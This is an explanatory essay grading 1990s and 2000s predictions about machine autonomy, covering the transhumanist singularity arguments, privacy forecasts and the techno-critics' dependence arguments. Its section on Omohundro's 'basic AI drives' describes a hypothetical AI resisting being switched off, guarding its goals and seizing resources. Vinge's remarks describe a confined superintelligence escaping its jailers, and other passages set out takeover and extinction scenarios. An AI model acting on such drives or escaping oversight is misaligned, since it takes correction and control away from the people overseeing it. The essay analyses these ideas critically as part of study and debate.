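# Which 1990s and 2000s Worries About Machine Autonomy Came True

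## What the writers feared and how to grade it

Machine autonomy means that a machine or program acts, decides or copies itself without a person directing each step. Between 1990 and 2009, various writers warned about its consequences. Some expected machines to watch everyone or take most jobs, while others expected them to fight wars, reproduce or escape human control. They wrote before the present kind of AI existed, and many of the dates they named have passed, so we can now check those predictions.

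Most of the warnings came from three groups. Transhumanists, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected technology to raise intelligence above the human level. They mostly welcomed this but also warned of the dangers. Techno-critics held that technology as a system reshapes or subordinates the people who use it, whatever its owners intend. Activists campaigned to ban, limit or regulate particular technologies. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, for example, campaigned against surveillance.

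### The machines of the time

The AI of those years gave the writers little evidence to work from. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Companies ran expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, which worked badly on cases the rules left out. The "intelligent agent" was the fashionable idea on the young web, but the term had no settled meaning. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) surveyed what researchers meant by it and compared the different kinds of agent to drivers, from a backseat driver to a taxi driver. A decade later, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006), the agents in everyday use sorted email, filled in web forms and watched competitors' prices. Most such tools contained no AI. Robots had advanced about as far as the vacuum cleaner.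 *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) counted more than five million home robots sold by iRobot and 140,000 miles of road tests by Google's driverless cars.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which software sorts photographs into a thousand categories. AI Index (2019) credits their entry with reviving interest in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Neural networks were decades old by then, but few people had expected so much of them. After 2012, programs' abilities came increasingly from training and less from rules people had written. The date of a warning therefore matters when judging it, because someone who wrote in 2016 that machines might learn things their makers never intended could point to machines that did, while someone who wrote it in 1996 was mostly reasoning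 from first principles or science fiction.

### Common worries and famous ones

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is a better guide to what people worried about at the time than the essays that people still quote. It holds more than 4,200 statements about the future of networks, made by 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a communications professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. They listed 200 internet personalities, spent eight months searching books, periodicals and the web for those names, and kept every prediction they found, whoever made it. Elon University says the collection is only a sample and slightly overrepresents Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte because they wrote whole books of predictions. Nobody at Elon marked the statements right or wrong.

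Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists privacy and surveillance, employment, and intelligent agents as separate topics. The database's privacy entries sound familiar. One, from a 1994 textbook, describes personal data reaching employers, insurers, banks and even university tenure committees. Another describes fears of Big Brother, lost privacy and computers displacing people as already current twenty years earlier. Hollywood had taken up the theme by the end of the decade, and in *Imagining Surveillance*, Agre (1999) addressed a conference of privacy regulators on the thriller *Enemy of the State*.

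Elon University's archive also includes predictions of the end of the human race. Moravec predicted that robots would be as smart as people by 2040 and would then evolve on their own and make humans extinct in their present form, an outcome he welcomed. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said that smarter-than-human machines would end the human era. Both statements come from 1995 interviews in one magazine, *Wired*, so they are good evidence that the idea was in print but rather weak evidence that many people shared it.

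Newspaper coverage is a second source of evidence. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and extracted the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which came to just over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's articles about AI that expressed each hope or concern.

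Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles expressing concern about losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and concern about jobs rose sharply near the end. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when the industry was failing to deliver on its promises, and then declined. Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995, the year *Wired* printed both interviews, and didn't rise sharply until late 2009. So for nearly the whole period, the writers who feared runaway machines were addressing a public that heard little about AI, and mostly good things.

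The numbers are rough. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if a single worker ticked it, because a two-vote rule missed 41% of the real cases in a trial on the military concern. Under the single-tick rule, about one tick in five was wrong. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, so the figure for any one year in the 1990s must rest on a handful of articles. Surveillance is not among the seven concerns the workers could tick, so the study cannot show how the privacy worry rose or fell.

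Surveys of experts fill some of the gap. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) found that most respondents expected attacks on the network's infrastructure within ten years, a fear of other people more than of machines. In a follow-up survey in late 2005 and early 2006, 742 respondents were asked directly about machine autonomy. The survey described a world in 2020 where intelligent agents had pushed human input out of activities such as surveillance and security, and where nobody would notice the resulting dangers and dependencies until it was too late to reverse them. According to InternetNews' *Internet Visionaries*, 42% agreed. That is a large share for a supposedly fringe worry, though it is not clear what they were agreeing to.

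### Splitting a claim

Many of the engineers who rejected the scenario were objecting to one phrase in it, "impossible to reverse". In the answers that Pew Research Center printed, David Clark of MIT thought that agents and automated control would be everywhere, but that society would keep its ability to regulate them. Glenn Ricart, a trustee of the Internet Society, thought that the automation of surveillance and security would be nearly complete, but that people could still reverse it. These forecasts are almost the same, but Clark's answer appears among the objections to the scenario and Ricart's begins "I truly do agree".

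The solution is to split a claim into parts before grading it. A warning about technology usually has four parts: a mechanism (what causes the trouble), an actor (who or what does it), a harm (what follows) and a date (by when). In the 2006 scenario, the mechanism is the removal of human input, the actor is a mass of agents and control systems, the harm is a dependence that nobody can undo, and the date is 2020. Clark and Ricart accept the mechanism but deny the harm. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also starts by splitting forecasts into parts, then tests its scheme on five well-known cases, one of them Kurzweil's.

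Each part can then get one of four verdicts. It *materialized* if events matched the wording on any ordinary reading. It *materialized in part* if what the writer predicted happened later, in a weaker form, or to far fewer people than the writer said. It *did not materialize* if the date passed and nothing of the kind had happened. It is *pending* if the date still lies ahead or the matter is undecided. A claim with no date can stay pending forever, and that should count against it.

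Even with the parts laid out, a grader can go wrong in several ways, most commonly because the prediction is loosely worded. Kurzweil predicted in the 1990s that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". One critic marked this false. Kurzweil marked it true, on the grounds that people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. The sentence allows both readings, and neither is dishonest. If a writer makes enough predictions like this, their record will depend on how friendly the judge is.

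Hindsight also distorts grading, but less obviously. The sociologist Gary Marx wrote a set of privacy predictions for a 1994 catalog and reread them in 2020. In a note added to Marx (1994), he finds a single miss, a medical card that people would carry around (the records went to the cloud instead), and adds that the article even anticipated Alexa, Amazon's talking speaker. It may have, but a reader who owns a talking speaker will see a prediction of it in many old texts where a reader in 1994 would have seen only a general remark about gadgets that listen.

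Some predictions were already true when they were made. Thirty-four volunteers graded Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and they rated truest his prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. It was already an issue in 1999, so expecting it to last took little foresight. The 2006 survey ran into a similar difficulty. Anthony Rutkowski of the internet company VeriSign told Pew Research Center that autonomous technology was already widespread and indispensable, so calling it a problem was "fairly clueless".

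Then there is memory, which keeps the hits. In 1985 Larry Hunter wrote in the *Whole Earth Review* that the coming revolution lay in analyzing information people already shared willingly, and not in cameras in the bedroom. Gizmodo's *Predictions for Privacy in the Age of Facebook (from 1985!)* revived the article because it fitted Facebook so well. Nobody revives Michael Dahan, an Israeli academic who told Pew Research Center that before 2020 every newborn in the industrialized countries would carry an implanted radio chip. Wrong skeptics vanish in the same way. In 1995 one contributor to a volume on learning technologies wrote that computer search would never have "even the most rudimentary understanding" of what it was looking for, and the remark survives mainly because Elon University filed it. An archive that somebody gathered without regard to how things turned out is the best protection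 against this. (A warning can also fail because people acted on it, a complication that matters most for the activists.)

### A worked example

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political and social issue, with "practically every move" of each individual stored in a database somewhere. This prediction involves a limited kind of machine autonomy, since no clerk decides to write the record. The volunteers rated it 1.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), which made it the second most accurate of 105 statements.

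*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to judge only accuracy, to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, and to settle any ambiguity by intuition. Those rules were sensible for grading 105 statements, but a bold forecast and a platitude can earn the same mark under them, so the 1.4 leaves open how much Kurzweil foresaw.

The mechanism, the automatic recording of daily life, materialized well before the deadline. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy* (2014) already called the tracking of people's lives and the "databasing" of personal information prevalent. "Each individual" is too strong, since billions of people had no internet access in 2019, but the description is fair for anyone with a smartphone. There is no actor to grade, because the records are only said to be "somewhere", though it matters considerably to the person recorded whether an advertiser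 or the secret police holds them. The predicted harm, that privacy would remain an issue, also materialized. The European Union brought in a sweeping data protection law in 2018, though "an issue" is a very mild harm to predict. The encryption half of the sentence materialized too. WhatsApp, for one, had switched on end-to-end encryption for all its users by 2016. This part was also easy to satisfy, because it required only that people *try* to protect themselves.

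The 2019 date adds almost no information, because the same book makes nearly the same claim about 2009, and the later version mostly allows ten more years for it to come true. For 2009, the book predicts that electronic communication will leave "a highly detailed trail of every person's every move", that privacy will have become a primary political issue, and that unbreakable encryption will be popular. Kurzweil graded all of this correct in 2010.

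The database part was hardly surprising in 1999. Four years earlier, an entry now in Elon University's *Privacy and Information* had described a digital profile so complete that it would be "like having another self living in a parallel dimension", and had said that even people who never owned a computer would have one. It was also a safe bet that privacy would stay a political issue. People were already campaigning for encryption, and Kurzweil cites a 1998 joint statement in its favor by the American Civil Liberties Union and two privacy groups. But a well-informed reader might have doubted that both halves would hold at once. Many of the programmers who campaigned for private cryptography in the 1990s hoped that strong codes would protect people from surveillance. If they had been right, the first half of Kurzweil's sentence would have made the second half false. But encryption mainly keeps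 outsiders from reading a message on its way. It doesn't stop the company that runs the service from keeping its own records of who used it, when and from where.

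## The transhumanists: machines will outgrow people

Privacy was a side issue in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book's main claim was that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades, something Vinge and Moravec had been arguing for years. None of the three set the case out as a list of premises, but in its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and will keep growing for decades.
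2. Within those decades, affordable computers will match the raw processing power of a human brain.
3. Once the hardware exists, someone will write or evolve software that makes it as intelligent as a person.
4. Designing machines is intellectual work, so machines at that level will design better ones, which will design still better ones, faster each time.
5. Every advance along the way gives its owner an edge over rivals, so no company or government can afford to stop.

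If all five hold, machines far more intelligent than people will arrive fairly soon, whether or not most people want them. The step from hardware to software looks the weakest, since a fast computer with a bad program is useless.

### Vinge's essay

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. To tie the prediction to fixed dates, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because he thought our existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

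Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a superhuman computer. A large network and its users might "wake up" as a single intelligence. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend on better hardware, and its steady progress was his main evidence. Having several routes also made him more confident. He called the human-computer partnership intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. But he couldn't show that it was safer. It might create "a rather sinister elite" with competitive instincts that a machine built from scratch could lack.

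Vernor Vinge took the idea of runaway machine improvement from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace us by a similar margin. He conceded that the software would probably be hard to write, with many false starts. In that case, human-level machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain, which would delay the runaway without preventing it.

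Vinge believed competition would drive development forward, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, he argued, each advance in automation would still bring an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The argument is strong because it doesn't require anyone to want the final outcome, only that each competitor prefer the next step to falling behind. But it assumes that rivals cannot agree to stop and then enforce the agreement, and Vinge offered no evidence for that beyond the size of the advantages.

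Vinge also listed signs to watch for. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and eventually cause true technological unemployment. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon seem commonplace. Science-fiction writers already found that they couldn't see past the next few decades, and people in other creative fields would have the same trouble. Critics of machine intelligence would meanwhile get good press, because the hardware would still be too weak for anyone to prove them wrong. The event would probably surprise even the researchers, and he imagined one of them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Vinge also described a sign that the event would not happen. If the brain was far more powerful than most people thought, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would have managed to automate the design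 work.

### Moravec's arithmetic

Vinge described a 1992 workshop where experts disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. Most accepted Moravec's view that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of a thousand of it, while others suspected the brain was ten billion times more powerful.

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of the book *Robot*, gives the calculation. The retina reports edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Computer speed is measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions per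 second, so:

- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The second line is much less secure than the first. It assumes that the rest of the brain computes like the retina, and its result depends on how size is measured. Moravec compared volumes, but by his own neuron counts (100 billion in the brain, 100 million in the retina), the brain is only 1,000 times larger, which lowers the estimate a hundredfold. He also assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and admitted that his figure was probably too low for simulating neurons one by one.

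But with exponential growth, mistakes like this have little effect on the predicted date. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, estimated that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, a hundredfold error moves the date by about thirteen years. He thought price mattered more. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but nobody would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait until computing power was cheap.

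*Robot* also compares people to the marsupials of South America. When the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, although their advantages were slight. Moravec expected superior robots to affect humans in the same way "in a completely free marketplace". Robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, even if no robot attacked them. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

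Moravec's prediction depended on a free marketplace, and he said that taxes on robot labor could support people in style, perhaps for a long while. In the plan he described in 1993, humans would keep the vote, tax the robot companies, and gradually lower the retirement age toward birth. This protection would not exist beyond Earth, where any being that failed to keep up with its neighbors would probably be "eaten".

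### The law of accelerating returns

The first premise had a weakness, because transistors cannot shrink forever. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, but argued that this would not matter. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Chips were the fifth technology in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and each new one had taken over when the one before it reached its limits.

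Kurzweil explained this with a general law that progress in any evolutionary process is exponential, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He argued that success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself grows. He treated life and technology as one continuous evolutionary process, and estimated that its overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. He therefore claimed that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate and the rate doubles each decade after that: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is about 20,000.

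Critics have mostly accepted the computing trend but disputed Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that one law sets the pace of both biological evolution and technology, because small changes in history could have altered either. A meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. They thought the computing trend would easily have survived similar changes. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used. Modis thinks that growth under competition always flattens into an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when it will flatten. S-curves can mislead too. Modis once fitted one in which internet use levelled off at around 72%, but use in the United States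 has passed 90%.

### From hardware to goals

After 2000, a younger group of writers turned to the question of what a superhuman machine would do, and hardware began to matter less to the argument. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far beyond the best human minds, among the ways humanity might end. His example was a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a math problem and kills the person who asked. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) called superintelligence potentially the most important invention ever made, because it would do the research that leads to all the others. It might surpass people in moral thinking, but its designers would have to choose its original motives. If they chose badly, it might convert the Earth, and then parts of space, into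 paperclip factories.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, argued that a machine would not inherit human selfishness or resentment unless somebody built them in, and that designers should make it treat its own goals as possibly mistaken and accept corrections. By 2008, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he was putting more weight on the danger. He wrote that human intuitions about other people are a poor guide to machine minds, and that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

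Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave the most systematic version. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute summary from March 2008, and its example is a robot that only wants to play chess. The reasoning has seven steps:

1. The system has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. The particular goal and the type of program don't matter.
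2. One possible action is to change itself. A better algorithm improves every future game, so the system will try to improve itself, and will treat any barrier as a problem to solve.
3. A careless change might alter the goal, and everything the system did afterward would then serve the wrong end. So it will study itself closely and make its goal explicit.
4. Goals can conflict, so it needs a consistent way to weigh outcomes, which economists call a utility function. Without one, it can waste resources. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A system that examines itself will remove such flaws.
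5. It will protect its utility function, because a robot that stopped valuing chess would play less chess.
6. It will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because then it would play no chess at all.
7. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and a chess goal contains no reason to care who gets hurt.

The aims in the last three steps are now usually called instrumental goals, because they help achieve almost any other aim. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, a machine might give itself the goal of taking revenge, even when revenge would set back its other aims, to deter an enemy.

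Armstrong and colleagues were nearly certain that an AI *could* develop these drives, but thought the claim that it very likely *would* needed more assumptions. People, after all, have goals and some intelligence, yet many don't try to become more rational, and many turn down power. They also disputed the fourth step of the argument, because an agent that someone could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice, and it might reasonably fear that rewriting itself around a utility function would destroy things it values.

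These are good objections to the fourth step, but the steps about survival and resources don't seem to depend on it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues without utility functions that if a machine's goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, it should try to get them. This version is much harder to deny, but it proves less, because a machine could seek a little more computing time and still stop short of hurting anyone to get it.

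### Where they disagreed

Moravec welcomed the machines as a "worthy successor" to humanity. Kurzweil expected people to merge with them, so that civilization would "remain human" in a broader sense. But he thought the wishes of unenhanced people would take up only a trivial part of the new intelligence. Vinge was less comfortable. He thought physical extinction was possible and perhaps not the scariest outcome, and wrote that he would rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

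They also disagreed about whether anyone could make such machines safe. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, thought people could confine them and examine their results before using them. Vinge answered that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually find a way out. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would weaken the machine, and competitors would prefer unrestricted machines. Moravec wanted to write laws into the core of every robot company and have the law-abiding companies police the rest. Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to stop machines from improving themselves, but that careful designers could still give them good goals. Vinge's point about competition is a problem for both plans, since rivals may not take the time to design carefully.

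The transhumanists disagreed about whether the outcome was inevitable or only likely. Fisher and Severini call these positions strong and weak "transformationalism", and put Vinge and Kurzweil in the strong camp and Bostrom in the weak one. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom said that the transformation depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that both were likely but not guaranteed. The two positions differ more than they seem to, because if each of the five premises at the start of this section were 90% likely, and independent of the others, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true. Kurzweil avoided such doubts by treating the growth of intelligence as the direction of the universe, which many critics regard as closer to religion than to science.

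Vinge fits the strong camp less neatly. His famous sentence begins with "if", and he described what a world without a Singularity would look like. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He was surest about competition, and Fisher and Severini partly agree with him on that point. They argue that a company or government that believes such machines are coming anyway has a strong reason to build them first, so if the machines do become inevitable, that belief will be a large part of the cause.

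## The techno-critics: people will come to depend on machines

The transhumanists worried about machines far more intelligent than people. The techno-critics thought much less intelligent machines could cause harm, because people and institutions would reorganize around them. They thought this could happen without machines having goals of their own or overpowering anyone.

The best-known version of this worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 in sixteen bomb attacks that began in 1978, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In 1995 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published his manifesto under duress, hoping to end the attacks, and his brother recognized him as the author. Kurzweil later quoted part of it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, naming Kaczynski only on the following page. Bill Joy came across the passage in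 that book. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the attacks murderous and "criminally insane". He still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt he had to confront it.

### The drift argument

The passage supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, and asks what happens if the machines make their own decisions. Kaczynski did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. He expected people to drift:

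1. Machine decisions bring better results than human ones, so people let machines make more of them.
2. Society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, so the machines' share of the decisions keeps rising.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
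5. People therefore have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decide.

Each handover makes sense at the time, so it is hard to say where anyone should have stopped. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Kaczynski argued that a new technology seldom stays optional, because once enough people use it, society changes until nobody can manage without it. When Joy raised the prospect of people merging with robots, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. Hillis seemed untroubled by this, but people drift into dependence by getting used to gradual changes.

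The argument is weakest between the fourth and fifth steps, because people can depend on a machine without obeying it. A city cannot last long without electricity, yet governments still tell power companies what they may do. Dependence turns into obedience only if people can no longer overrule the machines on one matter while leaving them running on the rest, or replace one machine with another. Kaczynski thought this would happen because he saw modern technology as a single system that people must keep or discard almost whole. This belief also shaped his remedy, to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". If people can remove parts of the system and keep the rest, they can take back some decisions without wrecking everything, and both the fifth step and the remedy fail.

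He doubted that keeping humans in charge would help much. Ordinary people might still control their own cars and computers, he wrote, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. That was already true in 1995, but he expected better techniques to give the elite more control over everyone else, whose work it would no longer need. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, while a milder one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind one would provide for everybody, find them hobbies and give "treatment" to the dissatisfied, which would reduce people to "the status of domestic animals".

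The claim about work matters most here. Rulers have always needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, who can desert, strike or revolt. A ruler who no longer needed them would have less reason to bargain. Perfectly obedient machines would make this problem worse, so a solution to Omohundro's runaway chess robot would not solve it. In a skeptical commentary from 2023, Pessimists Archive replied that over-regulating AI would almost certainly make elite control more likely. The commentary doesn't explain how, but one plausible mechanism is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put small ones out of business. That objection applies only to some rules, and a law that opened the largest companies' systems to outside inspection would probably make elite control less likely.

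### Dependence on stupid machines

Kaczynski's third step needs less machine intelligence than he assumed. A generation earlier, Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had already found incomprehensible programs in use. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) begins with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics from explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who disagreed with Mathlab's answer had to be disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics. But governments and armies also relied on enormous patchworks of programming tricks. Weizenbaum's examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. These programs rested on no theory anyone could state, so an officer who doubted their output had nothing specific to disagree with.

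In a later passage, quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum argued that once a computer is thoroughly enmeshed in a structure, nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole. He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it useful because it shows that installing a computer may be an "irreversible commitment". In his account, postwar society had not needed computers to survive, but American government and business embraced them so eagerly that they became essential. On this view, the point of no return depends on how people build around a machine, and they can reach it even when the machine has little intelligence.

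Weizenbaum also complained that people had "abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions". An ordinary person might ask whether anybody needs a giant data bank, while a technician asks how to make it safe. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner called a similar shift "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as the process by which people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests may gradually come to value whatever such tests can measure.

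Winner did not think that technology drove itself. He wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk" through the rebuilding of their own lives, partly because they believe that tools are neutral or that technology follows a fixed course. He criticized both beliefs. Since people can start paying attention to how technology changes their lives, his conclusion was much milder than Kaczynski's. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner asked where society should draw the line and say "here are possibilities that wisdom suggests we avoid".

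### Making software look smart

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought people gave machines authority because the machines were supposed to be smart, not because they produced good results. *Agents of Alienation* (Lanier, 1995) attacks the "intelligent agents" then in fashion and describes how users diminish themselves by deferring to them. Users begin to treat a program as a person, as a child treats a teddy bear, then think of themselves as something like the program, and finally confine themselves to what it can represent. Lanier's example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, whose owners contorted their note-taking to suit it. He argued that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the user's mind, and that a program loses its autonomy if its user can see and edit what it does.

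Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, applied the same idea to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. If the judge fails, the usual conclusion is that the machine has become more like a person. Lanier pointed out that the person may have become more like a machine, and that the test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the human judge is the measuring instrument. He thought people were already losing small Turing tests every day. For instance, Americans borrowed money they didn't need because they knew that credit-rating programs would give them better ratings for it.

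The credit example is better evidence for Winner's reverse adaptation than for the drop in standards that Lanier wanted it to show. Someone who takes out a pointless loan to improve a score may think the program is idiotic but go along with it because lenders use the score. Lanier's teddy-bear point has lasted better. *The Limits of Computation* uses ELIZA to explain ChatGPT, and suggests that OpenAI may have chosen a chat format in 2022 because it lets the system take on a persona.

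Lanier's objection doesn't apply to some tests. For example, nobody had to lower a standard for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov. Lanier also expected software to stay mediocre however fast the hardware became. His old laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and a far faster one ten years later took all night. He imagined a "planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone worked to keep bad programs running. In Scientific American's *The Wisdom of the Hive*, Kurzweil replied that Lanier underestimated technological progress, and Kurzweil was right about the quality of software. But Lanier had doubted only that hardware would be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the success of deep learning was one.

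Lanier and Kaczynski disagree about why people defer to machines, and the reason affects how easily people can stop. If machines make better decisions, as Kaczynski argues, people get worse results each time they take a decision back, so the drift toward dependence is hard to reverse. If people have talked themselves into deferring, as Lanier argues, they can stop and lose little. Which of them is right probably varies by program, and comparing results with and without the machine is the way to find out.

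### Joy and relinquishment

Joy's essay starts with people drifting into dependence on machines but soon turns to the danger that a small group or even one person could do the kind of harm that once required a state. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials, secret information and large facilities, but he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would take only knowledge. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replicating germs or machines would amplify it.

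Joy thought commerce would make the new technologies harder to stop. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, mostly in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies to sell, under competitive pressure and in small steps that each looked sensible. Even the atomic bomb had been hard to stop. The project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, yet when Germany surrendered, the project's scientific leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing. Joy suspected that the work really continued because it had built up momentum and the first test was nearly ready.

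Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected the alternatives because escape into space would leave most people behind, and the defensive shield that Drexler had proposed against runaway nanomachines might itself attack the living world. His model for relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons, on the reasoning that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. To enforce something similar for the new technologies, inspectors would have to check companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report violations.

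The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program in breach of it, as Russia admitted in 1992. Companies also had little to gain from germ weapons, whereas Joy conceded that the commercial and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* praised the essay but called the inspection plan impractical.

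Relinquishment also suits Joy's danger better than Kaczynski's. A government can forbid a laboratory to engineer a particular germ, but there is no single piece of research it could ban to stop the drift into dependence, which comes from thousands of offices adopting useful software. Winner's question leads to limits on what people may use machines for, and these would come closer to preventing drift.

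### Do institutions slow technology down?

Joy wrote that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Within weeks, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied that he couldn't see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. Brown and Duguid (2000) called this "tunnel vision" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

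*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) gives two examples of public opposition holding back a technology. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were around 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and technical problems had slowed construction. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European campaigners, Indian protesters and consumers opposed them. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the corn contaminated other crops.

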